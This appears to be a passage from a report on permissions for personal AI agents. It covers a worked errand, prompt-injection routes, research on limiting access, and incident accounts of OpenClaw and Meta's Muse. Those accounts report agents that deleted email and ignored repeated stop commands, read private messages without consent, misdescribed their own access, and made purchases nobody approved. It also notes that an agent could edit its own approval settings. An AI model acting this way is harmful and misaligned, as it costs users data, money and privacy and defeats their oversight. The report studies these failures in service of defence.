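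Restarting from an earlier point often does not help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. A restored agent can also repeat a payment that has already gone through. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching the same key to every retry of a request, so the bank can recognise the duplicate. A language model writes the request afresh each time. It might write "boiler repair" the first time and "heating call-out" the second, and a key computed from the wording would not match.

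### Twelve routes from text to action

The errand connects three sources of text written by other people (emails, web pages and calendar invitations) to four tools, for sending messages, changing the calendar, unlocking the door and paying. Misreading any source can lead to a wrong use of any tool, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 routes. The table gives an invented example of each.

| | Send a message | Change the calendar | Unlock the door | Pay |
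|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email** | Sends Ruth's address to a firm that only sent an advert | Moves the meeting to fit last year's appointment | Takes a courier's "we're outside" for the engineer's | Pays a forged invoice |
| **Web page** | Reports the fault to a firm with a similar name | Blocks out Thursday using old opening hours | Obeys an instruction hidden in a customer review | Pays for a yearly service plan instead of a repair |
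| **Calendar invitation** | Tells the engineer about a client meeting | Cancels the wrong one of two meetings called "Review" | Takes an engineer's visit to the office for the visit to the house | Pays the fee for a conference Ruth has not agreed to attend |

Only some of these routes need an attacker. A fourth source would add four routes, and a fifth tool would add three. The fixed-command controller has none, because no outside text reaches it. The count does not measure how likely each route is or how much harm it could do, and a wrong payment matters more than a wrong calendar entry. But it shows why checking permissions one at a time can miss a danger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that an agent's permissions may each look innocuous but create a risk in combination. Reading reviews of heating firms and letting in an engineer are each harmless alone, but a system that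 does both can open the door because of a review.

The assistant does not need every tool at once. While it looks for the warranty, it needs no tool that can act, so there is no route from the text it reads to an action. When it pays, it needs the invoice and the payment tool. However, text that the model read at step 2 may still be in its working context at step 8, so an instruction in an old email could affect the payment. To close that route, the assistant would have to carry forward only the facts it needs, such as the boiler's model number and the agreed price.

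### Access limited by time, amount and purpose

A standing permission to unlock the front door lets the assistant open it when the engineer arrives on Thursday, and at any time for months afterwards. If the assistant instead has a door code valid only from two to four on Thursday, it can't open the door with that code after misreading a message on Friday. Payments can be limited too, for example with a card number that accepts one charge of up to £150.

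Purpose is harder to enforce because a lock cannot detect why someone is entering. The same action can be appropriate for one task and excessive for another, a problem *SkillScope* (2026) identifies in add-on skills for agents. Reading Ruth's calendar is reasonable when the assistant is looking for a free afternoon, but not when it is comparing boilers. Designers can approximate a limit on purpose by restricting the details of an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says a permission should cover details such as the recipient and the amount. Permission to pay only the booked firm comes close to "pay for this repair", but it would also allow payment for an upgrade Ruth never ordered.

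*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of such limits for a home. Several manager agents each look after a group of devices and propose commands for them, but a separate root agent must issue a short-lived "lease" before any command that changes something can run. The lease records the permitted agent, device, operation and range of settings, when the permission expires, and the state of the home at the time of approval. The software in front of each device rejects any command whose lease has expired or doesn't cover it.

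In the tests, the system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections, and checking a lease took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. The trial was small, with about ten devices and no lock. Zhan and colleagues assumed that agents might crash but would not be under an attacker's control. The root agent, which issues the leases, is itself a language model, so it can issue a lease that it should not.

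### Predicting what a user would allow

An assistant with narrow permissions has to ask its user for approval more often. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) proposes predicting each user's answers, so that the assistant can present a batch of actions the user will probably accept.

Their method, PATH, arranges permissions in a hierarchy in which each one requires those above it. In the household example, "device control" sits under "home automation" and has three branches. The first leads through "smart devices" to "view device status", the second through "physical security" to "unlock door", and the third is permission to use the home's location. A user who refuses device control therefore also refuses to let the assistant unlock the door.

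A neural network takes in facts about the user, such as age group and concern about privacy. For each permission j, it estimates q(j), the chance that this user would grant j after granting everything above it. To make that estimate, it uses only the user's details, the permission itself and the permissions above it. PATH then multiplies down the hierarchy:

p(j) = q(j) × the product of p over the permissions directly above j

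Suppose q is 0.9 for home automation, 0.8 for device control, 0.5 for physical security and 0.4 for unlocking the door (these numbers are invented). The predicted chance that the user lets the assistant unlock the door is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.14. If q is 0.95 for smart devices and 0.98 for viewing their status, the predicted chance that the user allows viewing is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, PATH predicts that the user will allow viewing but not unlocking. A permission can't be more probable than one it depends on, so the predictions never contradict the hierarchy.

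That guarantee covers consistency but not accuracy, which Cui and colleagues measured in four tests. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen granted permission above a randomly chosen ungranted one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. F1 combines the share of predicted grants that were correct with the share of actual grants that the model found.

| Test | Users | AUC | F1 |
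|---|---|---|---|
| Company permissions, independent decisions | 2,000 simulated | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Company permissions, correlated decisions | 2,000 simulated | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Home, office and other personal permissions | 500 written by ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Sharing personal data with an assistant | 201 real people | 0.68 | 0.41 |

The results are weakest for real people. PATH ranked the ungranted item above the granted one in about a third of pairs. It had the best F1 of the five methods tested, but an existing method matched its AUC. The test group was small, with 51 people. The other 150 were used for training, along with 500 users that ChatGPT generated from them.

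The door permission appears only in the ChatGPT test. That test's prompt listed unlocking a door among the dangerous actions that users should refuse or skip more often, and it prioritised a valid hierarchy over realistic behaviour. The data therefore can't show how willing people are to let an assistant open their door. The 201 real participants answered questions about sharing data, such as whether an assistant could use their front-door video. The researchers counted only "Yes, always share" as a grant and grouped "Yes, but ask me first" with "No, never share", although "ask me first" is often the most useful answer for an errand like Ruth's.

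The hierarchy fits the errand badly. Viewing a device's status sits below device control, so a user cannot let the assistant check the boiler without first allowing device control in general. "Make payment" requires both "transactions" and "booking", and booking belongs to travel websites, although there is a separate permission to pay bills. When a permission has two parents, PATH multiplies their probabilities as though the decisions were independent. If 80 percent of users grant both parents and the rest grant neither, the actual upper limit for the payment permission is 80 percent, but the formula gives 64 percent. No permission in the hierarchy includes a time, an amount or a purpose, so it cannot represent a two-hour door code.

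### How much access the errand needs

A general assistant seems to need broad access because nobody can list its steps in advance, though in Ruth's errand it needs this mainly for reading. It may have to search her whole mailbox, since a search for the manufacturer's name would miss the kitchen builder's email. That access can be read-only and end after an hour. With a calendar that shows only free and busy times, the assistant could find a slot but couldn't tell whether the three o'clock meeting is a client presentation or an informal chat.

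The steps that change something need much less access. The assistant has to write to one firm, move one meeting, create one door code and make one payment. It can't know which firm or meeting at the start, but it knows by the time it acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to do this outside the model: an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential it never received.

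Broad access often comes from how services bundle permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from programming, in which one common type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository its user can reach. If a mailbox connector offered only "read and send everything", Ruth would likewise have to choose between granting too much access and granting none.

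An assistant with broad access may use more of it than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models on 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30 percent of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10 percent, mostly after narrow tools had failed. It chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The failures were temporary, so a second attempt with a narrow tool would have worked. Similarly, an assistant that meets a busy booking page might turn to a tool with access to Ruth's whole account.

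Labels can reduce this. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, labelled each tool in the same tasks with its power, from 1 to 10. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, they mainly delayed that use until each narrow tool had failed once. In the best configuration, which combined the labels with an instruction to prefer narrow tools, the agent completed 51 percent of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 19 percent. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the labels alongside enforced limits, not instead of them.

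Narrow access would be somewhat less convenient for Ruth, but it would not require eight separate approvals. Once the assistant has found a slot, she could approve the firm, the price limit, the new meeting time and the door code in one prompt, and see the invoice in a second. With standing permissions, she might see neither prompt.

The larger problem comes when the plan changes. If the engineer is stuck in traffic until half past four, the code will have expired and, with Ruth in a meeting, the engineer may leave. She then faces another cold night and perhaps a second call-out fee. A code that lasted until six would probably have prevented this, but it could also have opened the door for two more hours. A £150 payment limit causes a similar delay if the repair needs a £20 part that takes the bill to £160. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of narrow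 permissions should count such wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on the user, as well as the attacks the permissions prevent.

Approving each request is less useful when an errand repeats. For a cleaner who comes every Tuesday, approving a new code each week would add work but little safety, so Ruth could set one that works only on Tuesday mornings.

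## OpenClaw and the deleted inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source general-purpose assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting her email after she told it to wait for her approval. The developers' documentation explains how the assistant works and which limits the owner has to switch on.

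### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, built the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. In *Chancen der KI*, an interview in the Austrian magazine *trend*, he says he built it within an hour and wanted an agent to write code, make phone calls and book restaurants for him. He named it Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and users came to know it as Clawdbot. Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name, so he changed it to Moltbot, and soon afterwards to OpenClaw.

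When he announced the third name, about two months after he started, the project had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. In OpenClaw's announcement, he also reported two million visitors in one week. Those figures measure interest better than use, because anyone can star a project without installing it. Fortune (2026) links some of the attention to Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that launched around the same time.

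Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, but OpenAI does not own OpenClaw. A US nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project and keeps it under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and change the code. According to OpenClaw's statement about the foundation, Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially the technical ones, and OpenAI has promised to keep the project independent. OpenClaw's lead developer therefore works for a company that sells a rival assistant. When trend interviewed him in late 2026, he mentioned that dots, OpenAI's agent, had warned him that morning about a clash in his calendar.

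### How a message becomes an action

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. It connects to chat services including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. The gateway passes each message to a language model and runs the tools that the model calls. The owner chooses the model. If the model runs on a company's servers, any email the assistant reads is sent to those servers, even though the gateway runs on the owner's machine.

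The gateway groups messages into sessions, each with its own history. The tools include a web browser, file access and shell commands, which can run almost any program on the computer. Skills are folders of instructions, and sometimes code, for doing a particular job. A malicious skill could misuse all of the assistant's access, so the project tells owners to treat skill folders as trusted code. Memory files are plain text files in which the assistant keeps notes between sessions.

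Suppose an owner writes on WhatsApp: "Did the school email about Friday? If so, put it in my calendar."

1. The gateway receives the message and checks who sent it. By default, it ignores strangers until the owner approves them.
2. It adds the message to a session and assembles the text for the model, which includes the conversation so far, any standing instructions and notes from memory, such as the school's name.
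3. The model responds with a tool call, in this case a shell command that searches the mailbox for the school's name.
4. The gateway checks the command against the owner's settings, runs it and returns the result.
5. The model finds an email about an early closing on Friday and issues a second command, which creates a calendar entry.
6. The gateway checks and runs that command too. The model then writes a short confirmation, which the gateway sends through WhatsApp.

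This is the agent loop from the first section. Software outside the model can block an action only when the gateway checks a command or the mailbox or calendar service rejects a request.

To avoid sending a message twice after a dropped connection, the gateway uses keys like those described for payments in the boiler errand. These keys fail in the same way if the model rewrites the message.

### Scheduled runs

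OpenClaw's *Automation* describes two main ways OpenClaw can also start work without a message. A scheduled task runs at an exact time, for example to send a report at nine every morning. The "heartbeat" runs at approximate intervals, every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the gateway gives the model a turn with the full history of the main session, and the model can check the inbox, calendar and notifications together. The owner can supply a short checklist for these turns.

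Two other features affect what the assistant does unasked. Standing orders are written instructions that give it permanent authority over a defined area of work, and OpenClaw adds them to every session. Inferred commitments, which the owner must switch on, let the assistant follow up on something from a conversation. If the owner mentions a job interview, it might later ask how the interview went.

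Govindarajan (2026) argues in *OpenClaw Architecture* that the assistant feels alive but is "really just inputs + state + a loop". Much of its apparent initiative comes from a timer, called a heartbeat. Unlike a smart-home routine, a heartbeat leaves the choice of action to the model, so the owner can't know in advance what a run at 3 a.m. will do.

Checking afterwards is also harder than it looks, because OpenClaw's list of background work includes every scheduled task but no heartbeat turns. An owner who relied on that list to see what the assistant did overnight would miss every heartbeat.

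The assistant can itself create scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends. *Automation & Integrations*, an unofficial guide, adds that they survive a restart. OpenClaw's *Security* advises owners to deny the scheduling tool to any agent that handles untrusted text. Otherwise, one misleading email could lead to a job that runs every morning.

### What it can reach at home and at work

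OpenClaw can potentially reach almost everything its owner's computer can. It can run commands, read and change files, use network services and message anyone on a connected chat service. If the browser is already logged in to a shop or a bank, the model can act in those accounts. A paired phone or laptop can also give it access to a camera, screen recording and location.

At work, the same installation might reach Slack or Microsoft Teams and any company account open in the browser. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that Meta and other companies barred employees from using OpenClaw on work machines. In the basic configuration, direct messages from every chat service share one session, so a note about a client and a note about a child's school can end up in the same history. The guided setup separates direct messages by service and sender.

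The owner decides how much of this access to restrict. The table lists the main settings and their defaults in the July 2026 version of the security guide. A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps the assistant's commands away from the rest of the computer.

| Setting | Choices | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it direct messages | Senders the owner approves, a fixed list, anyone, nobody | Senders the owner approves |
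| Which commands it can run on the computer | None, those on a list, all | All |
| When it must ask before a command | Always, only for commands not on the list, never | Never |
| Which sessions run in a sandbox | None, all except the main one, all | None |

The first default is cautious and the other three are permissive. The project calls the absence of approval prompts "intentional UX" (user experience), not a vulnerability in itself. It reasons that a personal assistant has one trusted owner, so the main danger comes from other people. According to the guide, most failures happen because "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". This approach gives owners little protection against their own assistant's mistakes.

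### Yue's two inboxes

Yue had first tried OpenClaw on what she called her "toy inbox". She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. She said this worked well, though she gave no figures. OpenClaw gave her modest but useful help by reading and sorting the messages while she decided what to do with each one.

She then gave it the same job on her real inbox. The developer Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the chat, which shows the assistant running commands in her Gmail account. One command searched the inbox 20 messages at a time. A comment in the assistant's commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its "keep list". Another comment was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone.

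At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the assistant what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The assistant kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer running OpenClaw, and ended the process. In a post that Willison reproduced, she compared running to the computer to defusing a bomb.

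It is uncertain how many emails Yue lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, but an AI system wrote that summary. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the assistant reportedly tried to delete her emails. The commands in the screenshot refer to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. If the assistant did nothing more, Yue could have restored them, though she would have had to separate them from messages she had trashed herself. People who had written to her could also have been harmed if she never saw a message that needed an answer.

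PC Gamer's blaming the deletion on "a rookie error" seems a little unfair, because Yue came close to following the project's own security advice. In a version from February 22, 2026, that advice was to begin with the smallest access that works and widen it as confidence grows. Yue started with an unimportant inbox. The test gave her confidence, but it was too small to trigger the failure.

### How compaction can lose an instruction

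Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the assistant lost her original instruction in the process. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold the conversation and the results of every tool call. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a session approaches the limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary and keeps recent ones intact. The full conversation stays on disk, but on its next turn the model receives the summary instead of the older messages.

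A small test would not reveal the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the window holds 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and each search returns 20 emails of about 500 tokens each. Every search then adds 10,000 tokens, so 20 searches, covering 400 emails, fill the window. A toy inbox with 60 emails needs three searches and uses 30,000 tokens, so the owner's exact words would still be in the window when the model finished.

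With the large inbox, the owner's instruction is among the oldest messages in the conversation, so it is one of the first to be summarized. A 2,000-token summary of a 180,000-token conversation might record that the user wants the inbox cleaned up and list the emails to keep, but omit the request to wait. The model would then have a goal and a half-finished job, but no restriction. The "keep list" in Yue's screenshot fits this account, since it suggests that the assistant retained its sorting work but lost the instruction to wait.

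Yue's diagnosis of compaction remains unconfirmed, and confirming it would require the summary that the model received. Another user suggested that the assistant might have had separate instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something.

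Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the assistant kept going after she told it to stop, because compaction keeps recent messages and hers were the newest in the conversation. They may have waited in a queue while the assistant finished its run, or the model may have received them and carried on. OpenClaw's documentation lists a `/stop` command that the software handles separately from ordinary messages, but the screenshot shows Yue typing ordinary sentences. A person watching an assistant delete her email is unlikely to remember the exact syntax, so a stop control should work without it.

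### Instructions and enforced limits

Yue's instruction to wait was part of a conversation, so it worked only as long as the model had it in context and followed it. OpenClaw's security guide calls such wording "soft guidance" and says that hard enforcement comes from software controls, such as tool rules, command approvals and sandboxes. The passage is about prompt injection, but the point applies equally to a model that loses its owner's instructions.

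Yue could have expressed roughly the same wish in several places, with different results:

| Where the limit is | Does it survive compaction? | What happens if the model tries to delete an email |
|---|---|---|
| A message in the chat | Only if the summary keeps it | The email goes |
| A note in a memory file | Yes, but the model has to read the file again | The email goes |
| A standing order | It should, since OpenClaw adds it to every session | The email goes |
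| A setting that requires approval for every command | Yes | The command waits for her answer |
| Read-only access to the mailbox | Yes | Gmail returns an error |

Moving the instruction to a memory file or a standing order makes the model less likely to lose it, but the model can still misread it or treat it as irrelevant. An approval setting or read-only access doesn't depend on the model following the instruction, because other software checks the action.

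OpenClaw already had such a setting. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), dated February 21, the day before Yue's post, says a command runs only if the general policy and a list of permitted commands allow it and, where required, the user approves it. Willison's description of the screenshot mentions no approval prompts, and Yue's posts do not make clear how she had configured them.

Requiring approval for every command would probably have saved her email, but it would have been tedious. The assistant was searching 20 messages at a time, so an inbox of 3,000 would take 150 approvals before it deleted anything. A list of permitted commands would reduce the prompts, but it would protect her email only if it permitted searching and not deleting. Permitting the whole email program would allow both.

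A sandbox would not necessarily have saved Yue's emails, because it protects files on the computer and the emails were on Google's servers. An assistant inside the sandbox could still have emptied the mailbox if it had access to it and permission to delete.

Read-only access would have suited the job best, because Yue had asked for suggestions, which don't require the power to delete. The assistant could have read the whole inbox without prompting her and given her a list. If compaction had then removed her instruction, the deletion commands would have failed. She would have had to delete the emails herself afterwards, or grant a second, temporary permission once she had read the list.

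Enforced limits have weaknesses too. They are usually less precise than instructions written in a chat. For example, "Don't delete anything I might need for my taxes" is hard to turn into a setting. Owners can also switch a limit off and forget they did.

A less obvious weakness is that the model may be able to change the limit if it can write to the place where the limit is stored. OpenClaw stores its approval settings in a file on the machine that runs the commands. The assistant's configuration tool blocks changes to the main approval settings, but an assistant with unrestricted shell access to the same machine might be able to edit the file another way. The security guide warns owners not to give the file tools access to broad areas such as the home folder, because these can contain OpenClaw's own settings.

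### What the project offers now

OpenClaw's documentation describes a safeguard against losing information during compaction. Before the software shortens a conversation, it reminds the assistant to save important notes to its memory files. This could preserve an instruction like Yue's if the model identifies it as important. The model would still have to follow the instruction, since the reminder does not block deletion.

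Under the default settings in the project's July 2026 guide, five months after Yue's post, a new owner's assistant could still run commands on the computer without asking. The guide also offers a much stricter configuration that blocks all shell commands and file access. Owners can then restore tools one at a time. With the stricter configuration, the assistant could not have run the commands in Yue's screenshot, but it also could not have used commands to sort her inbox.

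Steinberger now favors having a second agent check the first. In a talk reported in TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, he described a working agent that must negotiate with another agent for permission. He said the working agent often backs down or finds a simpler way to stay within the rules, and that this makes him trust it much more when he lets it run.

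A checking agent of this kind would have its own context, so its rules could survive compaction of the working agent's conversation, when an instruction in the chat might not. But the checker is also a language model, and an agent asking for permission can sometimes persuade it to agree. Steinberger gave no error rates, and he works for a company that sells agents. He told trend that he uses these "Guardian" agents at work, where each agent must justify actions such as sending files. At home, he said, he gives his agents a lot of freedom.

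## Meta's Muse and the messages users did not expect it to read

OpenClaw leaves most limits for the owner to set. Muse, an agent Meta launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, comes with limits already set, and Meta promised that people could use it safely without technical experience. Eleven days after the launch, Muse sent a technology columnist a suggestion based on private messages that he said he had never let it read. In November, Reuters reported that Muse could also read messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, even when nobody had connected Signal to it.

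### What Meta launched

People aged 18 and over can talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that the agent keeps working after the user closes the app, and that it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate. It also remembers details and makes suggestions unprompted. In Meta's examples, it turns a recipe saved on Instagram into a grocery list and recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

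Lance Ulanoff describes in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* how he let Muse look through his inbox, where it found an important message he had missed. He worked on a reply with Muse, which then sent it.

Meta announced several protections. Each user's Muse runs in Meta's cloud on its own virtual machine, a software version of a separate computer. The machine stores the user's data and the credentials for connected services, and Meta says no other user's agent can reach it. The user chooses which services to connect and what Muse can do in each, so Muse might be able to read email but not send it. Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. It can use saved passwords without seeing them, and the payment service Link can give it a single-use card number. An audit trail lists everything Muse has done and plans to do.

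### How Sentinel works

The automatic check in this design is a separate agent called Sentinel. Suppose a user asks Muse to email the landlord about a leaking tap:

1. Muse writes the email and tries to send it from its virtual machine.
2. Sentinel, which runs on the same machine but apart from Muse at the system level, checks the outgoing action. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.
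3. Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action, as SiliconANGLE describes.
4. If it finds one, the email can go. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

Sentinel's policies are kept outside Muse's conversation, so compaction, which may have removed Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, should not remove them. But a policy can be too broad. If Sentinel treated Robb's standing permission to answer Marketplace buyers as a policy, the message containing his address would have matched it. The launch announcement gives no figures for how often Sentinel approves something it should block.

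Meta describes Sentinel as a check on what leaves the virtual machine, but messages that Muse's app collects on a phone or a Mac travel into the virtual machine. Sentinel would therefore not necessarily prevent Muse from reading too much.

The virtual machine doesn't secure the app on the user's device either. Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* mentions that security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw that could have let attackers redirect dictated prompts to their own servers. Meta plans to release a version of the virtual machine later in 2026 that is encrypted with a key only the user holds. This would keep Meta from reading the data but would not reduce how much Muse collects.

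### Jason Aten's messages

Jason Aten, a technology writer for Inc. magazine, installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini that he uses to test new agents. Muse offered to help him find article ideas.

On September 19, Muse sent Aten a suggestion drawn from his conversation with Stephen Robles, his podcast cohost, in Apple's Messages app. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that the two had been discussing the iPhone 18 Pro and Aten's decision to keep the previous year's model. The suggestion also mentioned a message from an editor about a Monday deadline, according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz.

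Aten asked Muse how it knew. Muse replied that its Mac app could read notifications as they arrived and had passed the information to the iPhone app, but that it had no access to his chat history. Aten doubted this, because a few notification previews would not have contained so much. He investigated and found that Muse had been synchronising with the Messages database on his Mac and had reached row 187,462. He took this to mean that Muse had access to thousands of items from his private history.

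Meta replied publicly on September 30. Its spokesman Andy Stone said Muse can read Messages only after the user grants Full Disk Access in the Mac's settings and turns on the Messages connector in Muse. Full Disk Access is a macOS permission that gives an app access to almost all the files on the computer, including those of other apps. Meta added that even a software fault in Muse could not bypass the Mac's permissions.

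David Singleton, of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, admitted that Muse had described its own access wrongly and had not got the information from notifications. He did not concede any unauthorised access. Aten answered that Full Disk Access had been off on his Mac and that Muse did not appear in the list of apps that could request it.

Meta's statements are hard to reconcile with Aten's. If both steps are necessary and Muse knew what was in the conversation, either Aten took both steps or Muse learned its contents some other way. Business Today says Meta called the incident a bug, but the accounts that quote Stone and Singleton report a denial.

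In *Muse privacy and trust*, Manton Reece (2026) tested Meta's claim about macOS using his Mac app, Micro.blog, which, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox that confines many Mac apps. He added code to read the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. He then tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, which might already have Full Disk Access, but this brought up a system prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. The tests support Meta's claim for those two routes, but Aten's Mac may have had different settings from Reece's.

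Four explanations remain open, according to volny.centrum.cz, and choosing between them would take an independent forensic examination or a repeat of the incident.

| Explanation | What it would account for | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aten had granted access and forgotten | The suggestion and the synchronisation | He says access was off and Muse was missing from the list |
| A settings screen was wrong | Why he believed that access was off | He had checked Apple's list, which Meta does not control |
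| Aten misread the synchronisation record | The apparent scale of the access | Muse still knew what he had discussed |
| A bug gave Muse access | Everything Aten describes | Meta says this is impossible, and Reece found no way around the block |

The third explanation deserves attention because a program could reach row 187,462 in two ways. It could copy the whole history up to that row, or it could collect only new messages by starting at the newest row and recording its number as the place to resume. The number could therefore mean that Muse copied thousands of old messages or only a handful of recent ones. In either case, Muse would have needed some access to the database, which Aten says he never gave it.

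### What Reuters and its partners reproduced

Muse had more than 10 million downloads by the time Reuters published its investigation in November 2026. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Many of the posts came from an internal group for reporting problems to the team that builds Muse.

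One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer her sister's Signal message. She said she had not granted it access to other apps and did not recall being asked. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones, and that he had also been surprised to discover this.

Reuters described this post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. Together they asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device.

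| Device | What Muse used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Its permission to read notifications | It retrieved the messages |
| Apple laptop | Accessibility and screenshot tools | It retrieved the messages |
| iPhone | No route worked | The phone blocked the request |

On the first two devices, Muse bypassed its own connector system and used permissions the user had granted during setup. The testers were not Meta employees, so they presumably had the public version of Muse.

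The tests confirm that these routes exist. They don't show how often Muse uses them without being asked, because the testers asked it to read the messages. The employee said she had not. Still, the tests make her account more believable because they demonstrate the route her colleague described.

The Mac result also complicates Aten's case. Reece had tested the database and Terminal, but an app that can read the screen can see an open conversation without using either. Muse could conceivably have learned about the iPhone discussion that way, without Full Disk Access. But this would not explain the database record, and nobody has shown that it happened on Aten's Mac.

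### One permission, several uses

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message unreadable between the sender's device and the recipient's. The recipient's phone then decrypts it so that it can be read. International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* notes that the findings gave no sign that the encryption had been broken. Muse read the messages after the device had decrypted them.

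On Android, people often let an app read their notifications so that it can show them on a smartwatch. A notification often contains the sender's name and the start of the message, so this permission also gives the app some of the text of private conversations. Similarly, accessibility permission on a Mac lets a screen reader read the text in a window aloud to a blind user, or lets another tool press buttons for someone who can't use a mouse. An agent with the same permission can open a messaging app and read it much as the Mac's owner would.

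Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That may be accurate, but the employee's complaint may still be fair, because she could have let Muse read notifications without meaning to let it read Signal messages.

Her sister did not agree to any of this either. Signal users often choose the app for its privacy, but a sender can't tell which assistants run on the recipient's phone. Robles and Aten's editor were in the same position. Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026) reports Apple's warning that disk access can compromise the privacy of the people a user communicates with. Users can later disconnect a service or tell Muse to forget something specific, but neither step undoes an earlier disclosure.

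Other assistants raise the same problem. A critic in Fortune (2026) compares letting ChatGPT read Apple Messages to installing spyware, because other software reads the text even though the encryption remains intact. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT opens Messages only when a user's request specifically asks for information in them. Under that rule, it should not make an unprompted suggestion like Aten's, but the user has to know what to ask for.

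### What employees reported

The Reuters report relies on the employees' own posts for most of the incidents, which Reuters and its partners did not reproduce. The incidents fall into two groups, strange messages and unwanted transactions.

In early November, an employee who used Muse for weather and tide updates for fishing received an extra message giving two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared that the balances were someone else's. Others received career advice or messages about childcare that they had not requested. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* reports that Muse offered to write to a seller for another employee about picking up a coffee table, then acknowledged that it had drawn on a conversation that probably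 wasn't the employee's.

One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had signed his dog up for an insurance plan at $888 a month, when he had been paying $200. Muse also made up prices for products that people then bought.

Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Meta also said that employees use versions of Muse with features unavailable to the public. This is a reason not to use the posts to estimate how often ordinary users have such problems, but it doesn't apply to the Signal tests.

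Hallucination could explain a false bank balance, but it does not fully explain the Airbnb booking. If the employee's account is right, Muse spent real money, although Meta had said it checks with the user before a purchase. Muse may have treated an earlier remark as approval, or Sentinel may have matched the booking to a policy that was too broad. Either way, neither check stopped the booking. Meta's advertised purchase protections cover problems such as damaged items and returns, so they are little help with a non-refundable room. Muse's terms also hold users responsible for what it does.

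### Leaked or invented

Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to another person or were made up. If they were real, Meta had failed to keep its users' data separate and had exposed a customer's finances to a stranger. Made-up balances would not mean that data had leaked between users, but the assistant would be giving them false financial information with no indication that it was false.

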